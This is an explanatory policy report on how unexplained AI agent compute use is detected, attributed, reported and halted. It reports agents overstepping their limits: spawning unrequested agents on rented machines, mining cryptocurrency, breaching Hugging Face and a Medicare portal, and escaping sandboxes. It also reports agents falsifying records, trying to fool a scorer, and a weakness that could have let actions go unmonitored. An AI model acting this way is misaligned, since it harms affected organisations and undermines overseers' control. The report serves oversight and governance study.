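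An inexpensive language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded 94.6% of the posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 on a scale up to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and these described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misconduct or some doubt about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

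One of the posts describes a case close to the engineer's problem. An agent called JARVIS created a second agent, VISION, on rented cloud machines without asking its user, apparently because JARVIS had too much work. If the post is accurate, the user could still identify what the compute was for.

Two human reviewers also scored 52 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their scores agreed at 0.70, and Claude's scores agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose Claude as the best of nine models on those same posts. Agreement on how to read a post also doesn't show that the post is true. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the model to score conservatively and to mark down jokes, promotions and likely errors, but they acknowledge that some reports may still be fake or exaggerated.

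The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. The growth is hard to interpret because the count depends on how much people use agents, how often agents misbehave, and how often users notice and post about it. If, for example, use of agents doubled over the period and users became 1.7 times as likely to post a convincing transcript, misbehaviour per use would have risen by a factor of about 1.4. If use had grown fivefold, misbehaviour per use wouldn't have risen. Several popular new agents came out during those months, so a large increase in use is plausible.

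Dividing 698 by 183,420 does not give a rate of scheming, because the larger number counts only posts that a program had already picked out as suspicious, and nobody knows how many ordinary conversations took place alongside them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that transcripts can't establish how frequent a behaviour is or what mechanism produced it. They also found no clear cases in which a model's written reasoning misrepresented its real reasoning, and suggest that users may not notice such cases. An agent that successfully hid its purpose would never appear in the count, because its user would have nothing to post.

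Later figures have the same limits. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's number, and more than 1,600 so far that year. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), reports the same count, so it isn't a second measurement. The jump also looks less dramatic beside the 319 incidents of February and March. June's number must have been well below that, so the count had fallen before it rose. News of the Hugging Face breach broke in mid-July and may have made people more willing to post.

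The collection is still useful, much as doctors' and patients' reports of suspected side effects are useful to a medicines regulator. It is evidence that some behaviours occur outside laboratories, and experimenters can use it to decide what to test.

### Public authorities and warning levels

A public authority can sometimes demand records that other observers can't see. In Bollinger and colleagues' ranking, regulatory access would raise the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections and copies from low to high. But records often arrive slowly. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes.

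An authority also has to decide what scattered reports mean together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels to help with this, based on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Resource acquisition includes gaining higher permissions, recruiting people to help, and moving data out to keep a lasting capability.

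Level 3 is one step above isolated incidents in ordinary use. It applies when similar incidents recur across deployments or when two or more indicators appear in the same system. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

The levels are hard to apply to the July breach. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it reached another company's live systems, which suggests at least level 2. The agents took resources, falsified some of their records and tried to fool a scorer, which a reader could count as enough indicators for level 4, but this was one event rather than a widespread pattern. It is unclear from the scale whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote before the breach, took no position on the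 current level.

The warning levels also depend on what people detect. If an authority doubled its monitoring budget and found twice as many incidents, the level might rise even though AI systems were behaving as before. It might also fall if companies stopped looking. An authority could partly correct for this by publishing, alongside the level, how many systems it had examined and how thoroughly.

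Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, with too little time between detection and harm to contain them. They call for continuous telemetry after deployment. Huang and colleagues conclude from the same problem that developers should test in advance for the conditions that lead to loss of control, because actual loss of control is fully observable only after it happens.

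### Connecting the records

Four proposals would make it easier to connect a busy processor to a job, an account and a request, and parts of each proposal are already in use.

Compute accounting compares the work that chips could have done with the work recorded. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If recorded jobs account for 6.4 million and idle time and repairs for another 0.7 million, then 100,000 chip-hours are missing, equivalent to 139 chips running all month. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for extra duties based on the total computation used to train a model. But those figures are meant for charging customers or classifying models, not for tracking every chip-hour at a site. Accounting would also miss diversion within a recorded job, and it detects nothing if nobody reads the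 accounts, as Amazon found with a $1.8 million bill that went unnoticed.

Customer identification rules would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed such checks for foreign customers, along with reports on some large training runs. The department had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it. Identity checks would hinder an agent trying to open its own account, but not one running under a real customer's account, as happened with the forty processors.

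Agent identifiers address that case. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed labeling an agent's actions to show which system is acting and possibly who is responsible for it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent already signs its requests so that websites can verify their origin, and Microsoft offers businesses separate identities for their agents. On the cluster, a label could have shown that an agent had started the job and which of the researcher's requests it was working on. Labels work best for agents that stay within their software's normal limits, because an agent using a stolen credential would appear under somebody else's name.

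Workload classification infers the type of computation from signs such as memory use, network traffic and how steadily the chips are working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that providers could use such information to verify some of what customers do without reading their data. Providers already look for cryptocurrency mining, which is fairly easy to recognise because it repeats a narrow set of operations. Distinguishing a model's training from its everyday use is a broader version of the same task. But knowing the type of computation does not establish its purpose, since authorised tests of a piece of software and an agent's unauthorised experiments on it could look identical.

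Of the four, agent identifiers would probably help the engineer most for the least money, because her company controls both the cluster and the accounts. Compute accounting is more useful to an inspector who doesn't trust a site's records, provided the inspector can independently verify how many chips the site has.

### Secrecy, privacy and the power of the monitor

People often have ordinary reasons for hiding how they use infrastructure. In 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre that Google was developing under the name Sharka LLC. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the head of the city's economic development agency had known Google was involved but couldn't say so because the company had demanded secrecy. Residents learned of Google's involvement about two months after the approval.

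A company may want a nondisclosure agreement to keep land prices down or to hide its plans from competitors. In this case, no AI system hid anything, and the people responsible knew what the building was for. To a resident, though, a data centre with a secret user would look much the same from the outside as one running unexplained jobs. Outsiders who can't learn what a site is doing should first ask who has promised not to tell them. Local governments could also refuse to sign agreements that hide the user's name, which would reduce companies' bargaining power somewhat but wouldn't expose any customer's data.

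Monitoring inside the building intrudes more on customers' privacy. To learn what a flagged job is for, somebody usually has to read its instructions or files, which may contain medical records or legal advice. With the detector described earlier, a cloud provider would open about 365,000 legitimate jobs a year to find roughly 3,500 unauthorised ones. Customers with sensitive work would have good reason to move to a provider that inspected jobs less closely, or to their own hardware.

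Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle when the observer is also a competitor. If the law required site owners to inspect what ran there, SpaceXAI would see its rival Anthropic's work at Colossus 1. An independent inspector would avoid that problem but would hold valuable information about several companies and become a target for anyone who wanted it.

A monitoring body gains power over the people and companies it watches, especially if it can have a computing job stopped. A government could search records collected for detecting runaway agents to find journalists or political opponents. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international network of monitoring bodies, funded from outside the industry and independent of AI developers and any single country. Dividing the work among several bodies makes abuse by one of them less damaging, but it also slows the comparison of records, and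 comparing records is the main reason for having a network.

One compromise is to leave the records where they are and answer narrow questions about them. After the July breach, for example, Hugging Face could have sent model providers coded fingerprints of its stolen credentials and asked whether any of their agents had stored a match. The fingerprints wouldn't have revealed the credentials, and providers without a match would have disclosed nothing about their customers. OpenAI did have Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, so this question might have revealed the source of the attack several days sooner.

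## Who is accountable and who can order a stop

Knowing which company's agents carried out an attack doesn't determine what the company owes. It may have to explain what happened, compensate whoever lost something and prevent a repeat. These duties require different information, so the company can often meet some of them without knowing what the agents were trying to achieve.

### What the responsible people owe

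Suppose the agent on the engineer's cluster held forty processors that another team needed, so that team spent $3,000 renting machines to meet a deadline. To compensate the team, the company has to establish that the agent held the processors, how much the team lost and whose budget should pay. It doesn't need to know why the agent held them, just as a dog's owner may owe a bitten postman money regardless of why the dog bit him.

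The engineer can also lower the account's limit, which would stop the agent from taking forty processors through that account again, whether the cause was a runaway loop, a trained habit or a hidden goal. But she can't predict where the problem might reappear without knowing the purpose. An agent with a habit of starting machines will probably stop at the new limit, while one that needs them for a hidden goal may look for another account. Because she doesn't know which kind of agent she has, she must restrict it more than might be necessary, and the company loses useful work.

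An unknown purpose affects the explanation most. The engineer can still report when the agent started the job, whose account it used, which safeguards failed and which causes she has ruled out. "We don't know why" is an acceptable answer about the purpose, but it doesn't excuse anyone from answering the other questions.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

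1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it well enough and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, because the machine does what its design specifies.
3. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
4. It would therefore be unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of what it does.

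Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close. The mining on Alibaba's servers, which the team says nobody asked for, seems to fit his description well.

The usual view is that people who deploy an AI system are responsible for what it does, regardless of why it did it. TechRound (2026), relaying a report in Forbes, says that TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, places responsibility on the people who design, deploy, authorise or benefit from the system. The law has long worked this way in some areas. Employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, and keepers of dangerous animals pay for harm the animals cause even if they took every precaution. Under the second rule, called strict liability, a victim has to prove the harm and its cause but not carelessness.

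The third step of Matthias's argument is the weakest, because people can often predict a kind of event without predicting any particular instance. The UK AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. A developer that started 1,000 similar runs should expect about 80 of them to include such actions, even if it couldn't say which runs or what the agents would do. Insurers price car insurance the same way. Knowing this, the developer can isolate the runs or not start them, so it has the foresight and control that the first step requires.

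Matthias has a stronger case about blame than about payment. A careful developer might owe a victim money without having done anything blameworthy. But the gap between owing money and deserving blame shrinks as developers learn from incidents. After July 2026, no developer could credibly claim to be surprised if agents in a test attacked an outside company.

The reply is hard to apply because "the people who deploy a system" may include several parties. On the cluster, the researcher launched the agent, the head of her laboratory let her account start two hundred processors, and another company trained the model. People may blame the researcher simply because her name is in the log. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One solution is to let a victim claim the full amount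 from any of the responsible parties and leave them to divide the cost afterwards, so that the victim doesn't have to wait for them to agree on who was at fault.

### Mining on one's own chips

Both arguments depend on someone outside the company having suffered a loss. Laws against cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, punish unauthorised use. But Alibaba's team was working on Alibaba's infrastructure, and TechRound cites Forbes as saying that you can't cryptojack yourself. If the agent diverted only the developer's own chips, the developer bore the loss in training time and electricity costs.

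Matthias's responsibility gap would do little harm in such a case, because no outside victim is looking for someone to hold responsible. The reply to Matthias also accomplishes little, because the developer is fully responsible but only to itself, and compensation would just move money between its own budgets. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists economic or property harm to business. The entry doesn't help identify a victim, because its AI-generated justification describes different cases, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

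This case has no claimant, meaning nobody is entitled to demand an answer. Outsiders still have an interest in learning what happened and preventing a repeat, since the same model or training method could later be used on their machines. But no outsider lost money, so none will go to court to get the logs. Aviation has a similar problem with near misses, which injure nobody, so pilots and airlines report serious ones to public investigators.

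Small changes in ownership would alter the result. Anthropic uses chips at Colossus 1 that belong to SpaceXAI. If an Anthropic agent diverted some of them, Anthropic would still bear most of the loss, because it would be paying for chips it couldn't use. If the agent took over another customer's machines, that customer would have a claim for damages. A criminal case would be harder to bring, and Matthias's gap is widest in criminal law. Computer crime laws generally require a person who meant to gain access without permission, but the agent isn't a person, and the people who launched it may not have meant it to do that.

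### What four laws require

A public authority can act as the claimant if the law requires companies to tell it what happened. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws on the largest AI models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's threshold is 10²⁵. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

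| Law | Reporting incidents | Internal use | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Largely excludes models used only for research before release | No annual audit, but the European Commission can have experts evaluate a model |
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state's emergency office, normally every three months | None required |
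| New York RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | Follows broadly the same template as California | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries go to the state's emergency agency, normally every three months | Every year from 2028 |

The state laws are similar because legislators copied from other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions and structure of California's law and of New York's as amended. Illinois's main addition is the audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed before the governor signed the bill, auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law,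 including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. They must get all the materials they reasonably need. The developer pays them, but the payment can't depend on what they find. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) confirms that the signed Act includes the audits and the 72-hour rule.

Lawyers' and officials' accounts differ on when the Illinois reporting duty starts. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives January 1, 2028. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says the law takes effect a year earlier, and the reporting section of the Senate's version has no start date of its own. The same release puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At customer prices, 125 of the OpenAI researchers who use agents most would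 spend $3 million on them in about a day, so publicity may deter a large developer more than the fine.

### Whether unexplained use would trigger a report

Unexplained resource use that injures nobody would rarely trigger a report under any of these laws. California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, makes clear. An event counts if it is one of the following:

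- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only the provision on deception can apply when no harm has occurred, and it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

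The forty processors don't meet any of these conditions. Neither does the mining at Alibaba, going by the published account, because the team reports no injury and no attempt by the agent to deceive it. The agent's model was probably too small to be covered anyway. TechRound gives its size as 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model this size would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold and 56 trillion to reach the EU's.

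The July 2026 breach is harder to judge. A regulator could reasonably argue that it met the condition on deception, because the agents falsified some of their records and tried to fool a scorer during a test designed to bring out hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to deceive an imagined scoring program, not the company's monitors, and that the breach didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

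The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An agent shutting down part of a power grid could count as a serious incident even if nobody was hurt, but an agent diverting chips for a few days would not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, which probably excludes the research model behind most of the July attack.

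The duty to summarise internal risks could cover some cases that the incident rules miss. If a developer assessed whether unexplained compute use inside the company could lead to a catastrophe, California's emergency office would get a summary. But the developer decides what its assessments cover, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Illinois's auditors could go further if a developer promised in its framework to account for its compute, because they could check its records against that promise. A legislator who wanted to cover the mining at Alibaba could add a narrow duty to report any substantial compute use that a developer can't explain after, say, 30 days.

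### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

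According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This commitment is more relevant to unexplained resource use than anything in the state laws. It applies whatever the number of deaths or amount of damage, so the July breach would clearly have violated it. An agent that mines cryptocurrency on chips it already has permission to use might not violate it, since it gains no new access.

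The accord makes a broad commitment but has weak enforcement. The one-page document doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company can choose its evaluator and define the task narrowly. The accord's main practical value may be that each signatory now has a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed, so staff who want to stop a system know whom to ask. The government also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

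### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The purpose was known in this case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

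| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness | 88 |
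| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials have learned of the breach | 92 |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the same breach to June 18. It happened before dawn on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in California.

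The PrimeMinister's office took 92 days to learn of the breach. The first 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded it. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before telling Australia, and the Australian government took another nine to inform the Prime Minister's office. A rule requiring OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it would have cut the 29-day delay by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54-day delay, which depended on when OpenAI looked through its logs. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began only after the Hugging Face attack.

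American state law probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. When a report is due, California and Illinois generally have developers send it to state agencies, and neither state's law requires them to notify the organisation whose systems the agent entered. A rule to protect that organisation would need to require direct notice to an address that somebody reads. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public and sat there for almost 36 hours.

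Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. It had alerted New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. Kwon also supported mandatory disclosure, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the government was considering it and reviewing whether the breach had broken Australian law.

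In August, OpenAI could have met its duty to explain, because it knew what the agent had been asked to do and what it had accessed. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI had to monitor its agents better and Services Australia had to repair its portal. Compensation is less clear. No patient appears to have lost anything, but the Australian government had to pay people to investigate, and the published accounts don't mention anyone reimbursing it.

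### Who can halt a system

Services Australia could close its portal, but it couldn't stop OpenAI's agent from trying somewhere else. The people able to halt an agent each control a different part of what it depends on:

| Who | What they can halt | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the agent | That run | Programs it started under other accounts |
| The operator | Every job and account it controls | Anything on outside machines |
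| The model provider | The agent's reasoning, by refusing its requests | Programs already running, and agents that use a downloaded model |
| The cloud provider or hardware owner | All of a customer's machines | Machines rented from somebody else |
| The site operator or power supplier | Everything at the site, including other customers' work | Anything at another site |
| A court or regulator | Whatever the law lets it order | Anything abroad or not yet traced to anyone |

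The people listed at the top of the table can stop one job with little damage, but may not know they have a reason to. Those listed lower can stop more, but with more harm to uninvolved people. A power supplier that disconnected New Carlisle to end one unexplained job would interrupt a site that could draw more power than San Diego.

Having the authority to stop a system matters as much as having the technical ability to do so. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call team saw the suspicious activity that preceded the Hugging Face breach and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A company could make stopping easier by letting anyone on duty halt a test run without approval, while requiring a senior person's approval to restart it. Toyota has long let assembly workers halt the production line when they see a fault. Letting anyone on duty order a shutdown would be dangerous at a smelter or a hospital,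 but interrupting a test usually wastes only time and compute.

Governments have limited power to order a halt. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power is best suited to models already on the market. In California and Illinois, the agencies that receive incident reports can review them and pass them on, but the reporting rules don't let them shut anything down. Illinois comes closest with a rule that, from 2027, bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee, though a company could meet both conditions while its agents were running out of control.

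An official halt would also have to be fast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour, going by the figures in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). At that rate, agents could take more than 5,000 actions while an email went unread for 36 hours, and more than 11,000 before a 72-hour deadline passed. Reporting rules help authorities learn from an incident, but stopping one will usually fall to people who already have access to the system.

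### How ready anyone is

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The research organisation RAND published the report in July 2025, a year before the breach. At the time, developers' published safety frameworks didn't agree on how to escalate a warning. Detection relied mostly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

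Later events support much of this. OpenAI's June warning reached people who didn't grasp its significance, and the Medicare email went to an inbox instead of an emergency contact. Somani and colleagues recommended clear escalation procedures with regular drills, and suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting and track compute. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. This is a good reason to act early on unexplained resource use, without waiting to learn its purpose.

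In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran tabletop exercises in which participants talked through a simulated, urgent loss of control at a leading AI developer. According to the Institute, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and upcoming models could do. Such exercises are better at exposing confusion about who decides than at measuring how quickly a real team would act, because nobody has to find a log or revoke a credential. A more demanding drill would have staff stop a harmless agent that had spread to several accounts and record how long each step took.

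In August 2026 the Institute rated that summer's incidents at level 2 on its warning scale. It found three conditions in all of them: the companies or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. In one incident, an Anthropic model tried and failed to get money for a phone number that it needed to open an account. A developer can correct all three conditions without determining such an agent's ultimate goals.

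### What the 2026 pauses involved

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It then halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is unclear whether Anthropic has resumed all of this work.

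OpenAI's second training pause began in September, after a safeguard failed and a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, though OpenAI didn't announce this until October 23. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had also paused internal use of its most capable models.

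Most of the work during those 11 days went into checking whether it was safe to restart. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers. According to The Tribune, the attacking agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says that it repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also says that the agents found no trivial route to the internet that they could use without being detected, which does not rule out harder routes or routes that its monitors would detect.

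The pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training for more than a week and recover. It is weaker evidence that a developer could do the same with a system other people rely on. OpenAI's customers appear to have kept their access to released models throughout, so the company avoided most of the disruption that grows as people depend more on a system. OpenAI also chose when to pause, whereas an outside order might come in the middle of a training run or a customer's work.

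Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes. The White House accord promises outside evaluators, who could verify such fixes before training resumes if companies agreed in advance not to restart without their approval.
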